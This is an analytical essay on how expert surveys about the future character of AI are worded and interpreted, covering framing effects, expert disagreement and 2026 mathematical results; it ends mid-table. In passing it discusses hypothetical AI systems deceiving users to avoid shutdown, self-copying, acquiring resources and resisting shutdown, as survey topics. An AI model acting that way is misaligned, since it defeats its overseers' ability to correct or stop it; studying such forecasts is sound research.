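Unpacking changes only the description of an event, whereas adding a condition narrows the event itself, so its probability can't rise. People who judge the narrower event more likely commit the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. *The Bayesian Sampler* recounts one of their experiments, in which people estimated how many words in four pages of a novel would fit a pattern. The participants expected more seven-letter words ending in "ing", which are easier to think of, than seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, even though every word of the first kind is also of the second.

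Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake among forecasters. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at an international forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Adding the invasion made the event less probable, but it also made the story more convincing because it gave a reason for the break.

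Scenarios about the character of AI often have this form. Kilian and colleagues' Emergence scenario combines an early date, current methods, a sudden gain in ability, and control by one company or government. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 60% chance, the chance of all four would be about 13%. They probably aren't independent, but a respondent who rates the story as a whole might still overestimate its probability, because each part helps to explain the others.

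The fallacy may also have contributed to the higher answers about losing control of AI. The phrase "future AI advances" leaves out how extinction would happen, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" includes a cause. Adding a reason for a trait could similarly raise estimates for a scenario about an AI's character. For example, forecasters might give a lower estimate for "the system deceives its users" than for "the system deceives its users to avoid being shut down", although the second is only one kind of deception.

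### Labels such as "agent", "tool" and "power"

A word in a survey question can make respondents more or less favourable towards something they already understand, or it can change what they think the question is about. "Agent" has the second effect because it has several meanings. To a computer scientist, it can mean any program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, while companies use it for assistants that browse the web and send email. In writing about AI risk, it often suggests a system with lasting goals of its own. Respondents who expect the same kind of AI could therefore disagree about whether it will be an agent.

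"Tool" has the opposite associations, suggesting something that doesn't plan, like a hammer. Someone asked whether future AI will be "a tool or an agent" has to choose between two words that can describe the same system. For example, a program that manages a company's accounts for a month without supervision is a tool to its owner and an agent to the engineer who built it.

The word "power" is vague and sounds sinister, and both qualities probably affect how people answer. If Grace and colleagues had replaced "take actions to attain power" with "obtain more computing time or money than their task requires", many respondents might have given a higher probability. That wouldn't prove that "power" had biased the original answers, because the new wording would also cover milder behaviour. Researchers would have to give everyone the same description of the behaviour and change only its name to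 measure the effect of the label alone.

### Remedies

Split samples, in which respondents are randomly assigned different wordings of a question, are the most reliable way to detect a framing effect, but they can't show which wording is right. They are most useful when the wordings differ in only one respect, as with the two formats for dates. Researchers should also report the answers to each wording separately, because a combined figure hides the difference between them.

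With option lists, researchers can also estimate the undistorted belief. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) developed a model for this, designed for experts who answer online or in a workbook. It treats an answer as a weighted average, as in the formula above, but also allows for respondents who stay too close to their answers to previous questions. In the language-model example, the expert answered 46.5% with two options and 39% with four. Dividing this 7.5-point difference by the 25 points between the equal shares gives a weight of 0.3. Correcting either answer for that weight gives the 45% that the expert believed. This only works if the weight is the same for both lists, and Ding and Feldman's results show that a weight from one question can't safely be used for another.

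Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't reliably keep respondents from falling back on equal shares. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the ranges also showed partition dependence. Checking that answers are consistent can also miss strong effects of wording. Ding and Feldman asked for the probability that each event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't. In nine out of ten comparisons, the averages added up to about 100%, including in questions where the wording had clearly changed the answers.

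Using numbers instead of words may not matter much. The doctors in Witteman and colleagues' study also rated twelve single outcomes on a scale with words, numbers or both, and the type of scale made no significant difference to any of the twelve ratings. The study had fewer than 30 doctors for each version, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it gives little reason to think that the five-step scale Grace and colleagues used for AI traits distorted the answers.

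Researchers pretest survey questions to find misunderstandings before the survey begins. They ask a few people to answer a question, then to explain in their own words what it meant and what they had in mind. Grace and colleagues tested their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, and partly based their suggestions about how people misread "full automation of labor" on such tests. They had good reason to keep the old wording, because changing it would have made the results harder to compare with those of 2016 and 2022. They were free to change the trait questions, which had no earlier results to compare with.

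An "I don't understand" option is a poor substitute for these interviews, because a respondent who overlooks "at least some" doesn't know they have misunderstood and won't choose it. Between 2 and 18 people chose it for each of the eleven traits, less than 3% of those who answered. Unusual patterns in the answers can reveal misunderstandings later. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing power or other input, surprisingly many people answered 0% or 100%. The researchers suspected that some had misread the question but could no longer ask them.

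### An experiment on a trait question

Researchers could use one experiment to measure how labels and option lists affect answers to a trait question. Suppose 1,600 AI researchers take part, somewhat more than half the number in the 2023 survey. All of them assume that an AI system able to do every computer-based job first appears in 2035. They then read the same description of the system obtaining money, computing time or access to other computers that its task doesn't require and nobody has approved. Each person estimates how likely the system is to do this during its first year of use.

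The researchers would make two changes at random, independently of each other:

| | "Does this" is one option | "Does this" is split into three |
|---|---|---|
| Heading: "Power-seeking" | 400 people | 400 people |
| Heading: "Use of resources" | 400 people | 400 people |

Each participant divides 100% among the options. For half of them, the two options are that the system does this and that it doesn't. The other half see "does this" split into three options, according to whether the system mainly obtains money, computing time or access. To measure the effect of the heading, the researchers compare the answers of the 800 people who see "power-seeking" with those of the 800 who see "use of resources". They compare the two lists of options in the same way, after adding up the three parts of "does this". Because each heading appears with each list, they can also see whether the heading matters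 more with one list than with the other.

Individual answers to the extinction questions had a standard deviation of 22 to 26 points. If the standard deviation here is about 25 points, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.5 points between two groups of 800. Splitting "does this" into three options raises its equal share from 50% to 75%, so a 3.5-point difference corresponds to a weight on equal shares of about 0.14. The experiment could therefore detect an effect as strong as the one in the job-offer question, but probably not one as weak as the one in the share-price question.

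After giving their estimates, 200 randomly chosen respondents would describe the system and the behaviour they had pictured. If those who saw the heading "power-seeking" wrote about coups and the others wrote about unpaid bills, the heading changed what they were forecasting, even though both groups read the same description. If both groups pictured the same behaviour but gave different probabilities, the heading changed how likely they thought it was.

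The same people could forecast when such a system will arrive, half by giving years and half by giving probabilities. The researchers could then compare how many people each change in wording moves from one side of the overall median to the other. This would test whether questions about character are more sensitive to wording than questions about dates, at least for the wordings they tried.

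## How far experts disagree, and whether character can be separated from timing

Even if every expert read a question in the same way, their forecasts would still be spread out, because each expert is unsure and because experts differ from one another. Researchers can separate these two sources of spread when each person gives a range of possible answers instead of a single number. They use a rule about variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean (its square root is the standard deviation):

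total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose two experts forecast what percentage of AI systems' explanations of their own decisions will be accurate in 2035. One forecast has a mean of 30 and the other has a mean of 70. Each has a standard deviation of 10, so each expert's own variance is 10², or 100. Both means are 20 points from their midpoint, so the variance between the experts is 20², or 400. Disagreement therefore makes up 80% of the total variance of 500.

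If both experts had standard deviations of 20 instead, the variance within each forecast would be 400 and disagreement would make up only half of the total variance, even though the experts would still be 40 points apart. The percentage measures disagreement relative to each expert's own uncertainty.

Murphy and colleagues calculated this split for LEAP's first three surveys. Across all the questions that let experts express their uncertainty, disagreement made up 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty 49%. Some individual questions were:

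| Question | Experts' own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 | 41% | 59% |
| The same share in 2040 | 48% | 52% |

Disagreement among experts accounts for a smaller share of the variance in the drug forecasts for 2040 than in those for 2027, but the 2040 forecasts are much more spread out. The middle half of the combined forecast runs from about 8% to 54% for 2040, compared with about 1% to 7% for 2027.

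The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Among members of the public, disagreement made up 63% of the variance. Their opinions may differ more than experts' do, or they may give ranges that are too narrow, which would also raise the share.

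None of the questions in the table is about character. In its main question about character, on the limitations of AI systems in 2030, LEAP seems to have asked for only one number per limitation. A single number has no spread of its own, so the question was probably not part of the calculation.

The result also doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions about character. If an expert gives a trait a probability of p, the variance of the outcome is p × (1 − p). If two experts answer 30% and 70%, that variance is 0.21 for each, while the variance between their answers is 0.04, so disagreement makes up only 16% of the total. Disagreement made up 80% when the same two numbers were forecasts of a quantity, because an expert can be fairly sure of a quantity, but a probability of 30% or 70% leaves the outcome very uncertain.

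Grace and colleagues took a more direct approach in their 2023 survey, asking respondents how much they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher. The answers measure how unusual people feel, which depends on what they think others believe, and they can be quite wrong about that, as Caviola and Saad's AI experts were. Researchers who mostly talk to people who agree with them might all feel typical, even if half of all researchers were sure that AI will have its own goals and half were sure that it won't.

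### Two months of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagree about AI risk. In this kind of study, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 22 participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project.

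The eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise each other's views.

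The sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of a catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

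Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible causes of the disagreement:

| Possible cause | What they found |
|---|---|
| The groups hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other | Moderate evidence against this |
| They expected different things by 2030 | The best single question would close about 5% of the gap |
| They expected different things in the longer term | Substantial evidence for this |
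| They had different worldviews | Many signs of this in the discussions, but no detailed analysis |

Each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group did, which is evidence that they understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

To test the second explanation, participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe. The question that would bring the most pairs of opponents closer together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that leading models can, without human help, copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

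Even this would do little to narrow the disagreement between one pair of forecasters. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If an evaluator found the three abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so they would disagree more. If nobody found them by 2030, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would narrow. The pair's combined probability that an evaluator would find the abilities was about 22%, so on average their gap of nearly 23 points would shrink by about one point.

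The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the world's population, at 30% over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The concerned group placed most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period.

The differences in worldview were mainly about evidence. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and assumed the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI. Sceptics thought extinction would require a chain of unlikely events, while concerned participants thought survival would.

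The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the study can't show how common either view is among experts. It mostly compared superforecasters with AI specialists, and some of the differences may come from the superforecasters' training in forecasting. The institute did not select LEAP's larger groups for their opinions about risk, and in those groups superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of comparisons.

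### The disagreements about character

Rosenberg and colleagues list four main drivers of the long-term disagreement. One is how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant area, which is about timing. Another is how well society will respond, which is about people. A third is whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI, which depends partly on the system's limits and partly on how widely people are scattered. Only the fourth, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, is purely about what AI will be like.

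Sceptics argued that an AI could have very many possible goals, few of which require getting rid of people. For example, it might be indifferent to us and spend its time on pure mathematics. One sceptic argued that deception takes effort, so deceptive systems would usually perform worse than honest ones. Another expected AI to pick up human values because people train it on human data.

The concerned group replied that an AI could threaten people without having any goal that mentions them. It might see people as competitors for resources, or destroy what they need as a side effect of another project. Like Stuart Russell's argument about self-preservation and resources, this relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate ones. On human data, one participant pointed out that a person can predict an animal's behaviour without thinking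 like the animal. A system could likewise learn to imitate people without acquiring their motives, and then act quite differently in a new situation.

The sceptics' argument from the number of possible goals is weak by itself, because instrumental convergence is a claim about what many different goals have in common. But as the sceptics also pointed out, instrumental convergence shows only that the behaviour it describes is possible, not how often real systems will behave that way. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much weight a theoretical argument deserves before anyone has observed the behaviour. This is why the worldview differences matter for forecasts of character even though they aren't about AI.

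The groups also disagreed about AI's limits, even where their forecasts were similar. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people's cognitive abilities in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and thought physical skills would take much longer than cognitive ones. They might have been forecasting a system with very different weaknesses from the one the concerned group had in mind.

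Sceptics expected different kinds of AI. Some thought it would remain more like a tool than an agent. Others expected agents, but thought the agents would share human values or that people or other AI systems would control them.

### Different beliefs and different readings

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from people picturing different events when they answer the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question about whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture a harmless incident that only technically counts.

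Suppose both people think there is a 60% chance that a program will copy itself to avoid deletion in a test, and a 5% chance that one will successfully resist a government. The worried person, thinking of the government, answers 5%, and the unworried person, thinking of the test, answers 60%, although they agree about both events. A researcher who saw only these answers would conclude that the worried person trusts AI more.

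A question about instrumental convergence probably had this problem. Participants estimated the probability of at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it in AI models by 2030, and the median was 65% in the concerned group and 14% among sceptics. One concerned participant called the forecast almost meaningless because it depended so heavily on who would judge the demonstrations. A sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to demonstrate it. The 51-point gap may therefore partly reflect views about what reviewers will accept. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe whatever the answer.

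The question about METR's findings names three abilities, which leaves less room for different readings, so the gap between the groups' answers is more likely to reflect different beliefs. After spending about an hour on the question, the median concerned participant gave 25% and the median sceptic 1%. But the question is about models' abilities, not their inclinations, and one sceptic noted that a model might barely have the abilities and never use them outside a test.

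Researchers could separate the two causes by giving both groups short descriptions of incidents and asking which ones count as resisting shutdown and how likely each one is. If the groups classify the incidents the same way but give them different probabilities, they disagree about AI. If the probabilities are similar but the classifications differ, they disagree about what "resisting shutdown" means.

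### What a test of separation requires

Even if a question is clearly worded, an answer about an AI system's character might mostly reflect how soon the respondent expects the system or how dangerous they think it is. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether questions measure separate things. Researchers ask the same people about several subjects, using more than one method for each, then look at the correlations between the answers. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 if there is no straight-line relationship between two sets of answers.

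Convergent and discriminant validity matter most here. Convergent validity means that answers about the same subject agree even when the method changes. Discriminant validity means that answers about the same subject agree more with each other than with answers about other subjects, including those asked with the same method.

For AI, researchers could ask about three subjects: whether the first human-level system will have its own goals, when it will arrive and how dangerous it will be. They could ask about each once with an agree-or-disagree scale and once with a number. Six questions produce 15 correlations. Here are some invented results, ignoring plus and minus signs because an early date is a low number:

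| Answers compared | Goals are a separate subject | Goals are not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Goals on the scale, goals as a number | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Goals and date, both on the scale | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Goals and danger, both on the scale | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Goals on the scale, danger as a number | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In the last column, a person's answer about goals on the scale predicts their view of the danger better than it predicts their other answer about goals. The question about goals would then mostly measure a general attitude to AI.

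The test doesn't require answers on different subjects to be uncorrelated, since someone who believes AI will pursue its own goals has good reason to think it dangerous. A low correlation is also poor evidence by itself that two beliefs are separate, because careless or unstable answers reduce every correlation. If half the variance in each set of answers is random noise, even two perfectly linked beliefs will correlate at only 0.5. To judge what counts as a high correlation, researchers need to know how strongly answers to two questions about the same trait correlate.

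### Tools and agents in Field's survey

The best-known attempt to find out which beliefs about AI tend to occur together is a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). "P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Field based the statements on objections raised in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

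Field concluded that experts cluster around two views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats this result as evidence of two polarised camps.

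The evidence does not establish that experts fall into two camps. Field calculated correlations between statements and drew a link wherever one was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. Such links can also appear when people's views vary smoothly, just as height and weight are correlated even though people do not fall into two distinct sizes. To find camps, a researcher would have to check whether the respondents themselves form groups with few people in between, and Field describes no such analysis.

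The survey's format could also have created part of the pattern, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. This tendency strengthens the links among statements that lean the same way, such as the three about tools, and hides some of the opposition between statements that lean different ways. All nine statements used the same scale, so the survey can't show how large this effect was.

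Each of Field's clusters combines beliefs about what AI will be like with beliefs about danger, which suggests that the two are hard to separate. But the average ratings from different professions suggest that respondents did distinguish between them:

| Statement | Subject | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Character | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
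| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | Character | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | Character | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | Danger | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers and academics were 1.7 points apart on danger, but only about half a point apart on whether AIs will be tools and less than that on self-preservation. If people had answered the questions about goals and drives based only on how worried they were, the last two gaps should have been larger. This is weak evidence because the sample had very few safety researchers. The published shares for each profession fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, which would mean only eight safety researchers. Most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, as did Field.

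Of all respondents, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Field found that this belief had little correlation with the other beliefs, but the survey asked about it only once, so the low correlations could be due to inconsistent answers.

Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Among people who were familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools, compared with 41% of the others. (According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of the idea, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) It could also be that worrying about AI leads people to read about the risks. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against Field's explanation, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates.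 Field's respondents also changed their views little after reading a short passage about AI risk, though that is a much weaker test.

The survey can't show whether views on character are separate from views on dates, because respondents weren't asked to forecast dates. Field uses "timelines" to mean answers to the question of when people should build AGI, from "never" to "as fast as possible". Someone could expect AGI in three years but want to delay it for a century. The nearest thing to a forecast was a statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which combines a view on timing with a judgment about whether to worry.

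### What the evidence shows about dates

The adversarial collaboration does not clearly separate disagreement about AI's character from disagreement about timing. The concerned group and the sceptics gave powerful AI by 2100 almost the same probability but strongly disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals. However, two people who both give an event a 90% chance by 2100 may expect it decades apart. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked by what year AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future, the medians were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

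The forecasts for 2030 have a similar problem. Participants answered the question about self-copying, resources and shutdown twice. In the first version, which took no more than ten minutes, the medians were 40% and 1%. Suppose that models could have these abilities only after AI reaches some general level of capability. Either of the following disagreements would then produce the same two answers:

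| | General level reached by 2030 | Abilities found, if it is | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about timing: concerned | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Disagreement about timing: sceptic | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Disagreement about character: concerned | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Disagreement about character: sceptic | 80% | 1.25% | 1% |

The two versions of the question also provide a limited check on whether people answer consistently. After more thought, the concerned group's median fell from 40% to 25%, while the sceptics' stayed at 1%, so the groups remained far apart. Fewer people answered the quick version, which may explain part of the change. Both versions asked for a probability in almost the same words, so comparing them doesn't test whether a different format would change the answers.

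Better evidence that people distinguish when AI will arrive from what it will be like comes from a question about economic growth. Participants considered how their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Such growth would probably mean that very capable AI had arrived. Ten would raise their estimate, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. The concerned group was divided six to five, with the majority becoming less worried. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others that AI this useful would soon be dangerous.

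Earlier surveys give mixed evidence on whether forecasts of AI's character can be separated from forecasts of its timing. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the research approaches participants favoured and the dates they gave, but some participants in the digital minds survey wrote that they had relied on their AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues' review links early dates to the belief that scaling will be enough, so views on how AI will be built are probably more closely tied to dates than views on its goals are.

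The adversarial collaboration can't measure how strong these links are among experts in general. The institute selected people with extreme opinions about catastrophe, so any belief related to catastrophe will differ between the two groups, and beliefs that are only loosely connected in the wider population will seem closely connected. The sample of 22 people is also too small, because a true correlation of 0.3 could easily appear as anything from about −0.1 to 0.6.

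### The missing answers

Campbell and Fiske's test requires answers from the same people about one trait in at least two question formats, together with their forecasts of dates and danger. None of these surveys has released those individual answers. Published medians can't replace them, because medians don't show whether the people who expect AI early are also the ones who expect it to have its own goals.

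Grace and colleagues' data could support part of the test by showing whether trait ratings for 2043 are related to forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, among respondents who gave both. But the survey asked about each trait in only one format, so it can't show how closely answers about the same trait agree across formats, which is the baseline for the other correlations. The ratings are also for a fixed year, and a respondent who expects HLMI in 2035 is describing a much more advanced system than one who expects it in 2080. The ratings should therefore correlate somewhat with the forecast dates even if both respondents have the same idea of what HLMI will be like.

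LEAP is better placed, because its panelists answer many surveys and the institute can link their answers over time. For its questions about AI's limitations and the arrival of AGI, panelists predict how the panel will vote, so the institute would need to ask them what they themselves believe about the first AGI, such as how likely it is to pursue goals that nobody gave it. A few months later, it could ask them to choose between descriptions of systems that do and don't behave this way. If all 277 experts who forecast the limitations took part, a true correlation of 0.3 would usually appear as between 0.2 and 0.4, which is enough to distinguish it from a correlation of 0.6 between two questions about the same trait.

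## Past forecasts of character compared with the systems since built

As of December 2026, only a few of the experts' answers about AI's character can be compared with real AI systems, because most concern human-level AI or a year that hasn't come yet.

### Neural networks

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013, 39.6% of respondents ticked artificial neural networks as an approach that might contribute the most to high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks, but this doesn't show which respondents were right.

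The question was about a machine that can do most human professions, which doesn't exist yet. Many of those professions involve physical work, so another approach could still turn out to contribute more than neural networks. Respondents could also tick as many boxes as they liked, so an expert who ticked neural networks, robotics, logic-based systems and whole brain emulation would be at least partly right in almost any outcome. Experts who left neural networks blank may have thought they would help, but less than something else.

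A single system can also satisfy several of the 17 options. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, running on one unreleased model, solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents worked in groups, exchanged messages and could run code. Another model then rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A lenient judge could credit neural networks, fast hardware, large datasets, logic-based systems (for Lean) and perhaps swarm intelligence, though a stricter one would object that OpenAI has not described the model's design.

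Survey respondents ticked neural networks more often than most options, though less often than cognitive science. On average, 28% of respondents ticked each option.

The newer dispute about scaling is also unresolved, because experts don't agree that AGI exists. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the company's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that about 80% came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for that figure from the public report. Sceptics can cite this as evidence that progress needed more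 than larger models, while believers in scaling can reply that larger models helped to find whatever else was needed.

David Krueger imagined many networks that communicate and sometimes act as one. This looks more realistic now than when he described it, though he had different networks in mind, and OpenAI's agents all used the same one.

### Physics papers before a month of independent work

Richard Ngo made a more testable prediction in the interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Ngo expected AI to have published a number of theoretical physics papers by the time an AI system could run on its own for a month. Predicting the order of two events has a practical advantage over predicting a date, because people can judge the prediction as soon as one event happens without the other.

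AI models have not yet reached a time horizon of one month. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, on largely software tasks, and doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 170 hours, or 2.7 more doublings. If the trend continued, models would reach it around September 2027, well before the 2030 date that AISI had extrapolated from an older, slower trend.

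A time horizon is a poor measure of independence. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. The estimates can also be imprecise. Lee notes that METR gave one model released in February 2026 a horizon of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) adds that the tasks METR used at that time involved no other agents and rarely punished mistakes. METR's November figure comes from newer, harder tasks, but their answers can also be checked.

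Running time is closer to what Ngo described, but still well short of a month. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work for more than 30 hours without human help. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes solution after about 88 hours, but staff moved agents between problems and passed the best ideas between groups.

The evidence about physics is strong but doesn't quite match Ngo's prediction. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, so it is more like part of a paper than a whole one. AI has gone much further in mathematics. OpenAI announced 377 results in one day in October 2026, and its Navier–Stokes proof concerns equations that physicists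 use. Ngo's order has therefore held for mathematics, and for physics if mathematical work on physical equations counts.

Ngo's reason, that AI gets worse as tasks lengthen, has held up less well. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 90 years, so it was a far longer task than a month of programming. One could defend Ngo by saying that thousands of agents had split a very long task into many short ones. If so, the time a task takes people doesn't show how long an AI has to work without losing track, and forecasters who use task length need to specify which of the two they mean.

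### Original insight, long tasks and self-knowledge

Most experts AISI interviewed in 2025 considered AI's lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. Agents that wrote scientific papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 are the best evidence that this shortcoming has lessened, but mathematicians have found many familiar ideas in them.

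One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof needed no new concepts and instead revealed hidden connections between old ones.

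The Navier–Stokes proof also relied heavily on earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces its method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Their solution needed an outside force that was not mathematically smooth. The AI agents found a solution with a smooth force, as the official problem requires.

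Both proofs would count as original insight if the definition includes combining known ideas in a way no expert had managed, but neither clearly would if it requires new concepts. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026, might meet the stricter definition. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, had found familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but thought at first glance that the new one was "completely different". The new proof is 17 million lines of Lean, so mathematicians will need time to determine whether it contains new concepts.

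They will also have to decide whose insight it was. Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes, and Alpöge admits to not fully understanding some of them. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it makes the limit depend on the readers as well as the machine, since the same 17 million lines could become insightful once someone explained them.

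Outside mathematics, the experts' complaint from 2025 still seems accurate. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

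Differences in the models, computing and tasks could explain why AI did so well in one case and so poorly in the other. OpenAI used an unreleased model and, by one of its researchers' estimates, several million dollars' worth of computing, whereas Epoch AI's tests included models that anyone can use. Agents can also try thousands of approaches to a proof and discard the ones with errors, but no program can check whether a report has identified the most important finding. AISI's list had separate entries for original insight and for tasks whose results are hard to verify, but the results of 2026 suggest that the two are closely connected, and that AI's lack of insight is most serious where nobody can quickly check the answer.

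The limit on long tasks is easier to judge. When AISI published its list in October 2025, people did better than AI on tasks longer than a few hours. Public models have since passed that point on METR's software tasks, so the limit is now much higher, though it still exists. At Anthropic, METR found that human researchers still controlled the research, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

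It is too early to judge the forecast about self-knowledge, because LEAP's panel won't vote until January 2031 on whether metacognition and continual learning remain a serious limitation. Epoch AI's results fit the pessimists' view so far, because the models preferred their own output to better human work, though such behaviour can have other causes. AISI warned in 2025 that models may state falsehoods confidently because their training rewards confident claims, or even because they are deceiving people, so a confident error doesn't prove that a model is unaware of its ignorance. Epoch AI's tasks provide little evidence about continual learning, which LEAP's item also covers.

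A better model can quickly overcome the limits of earlier ones. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although it made progress on a related problem. Anyone who took that failure as a limit of language models would have been wrong within about three months.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP asked its panelists in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. The results were:

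| By | Median expert | Middle half of the experts | Chance at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
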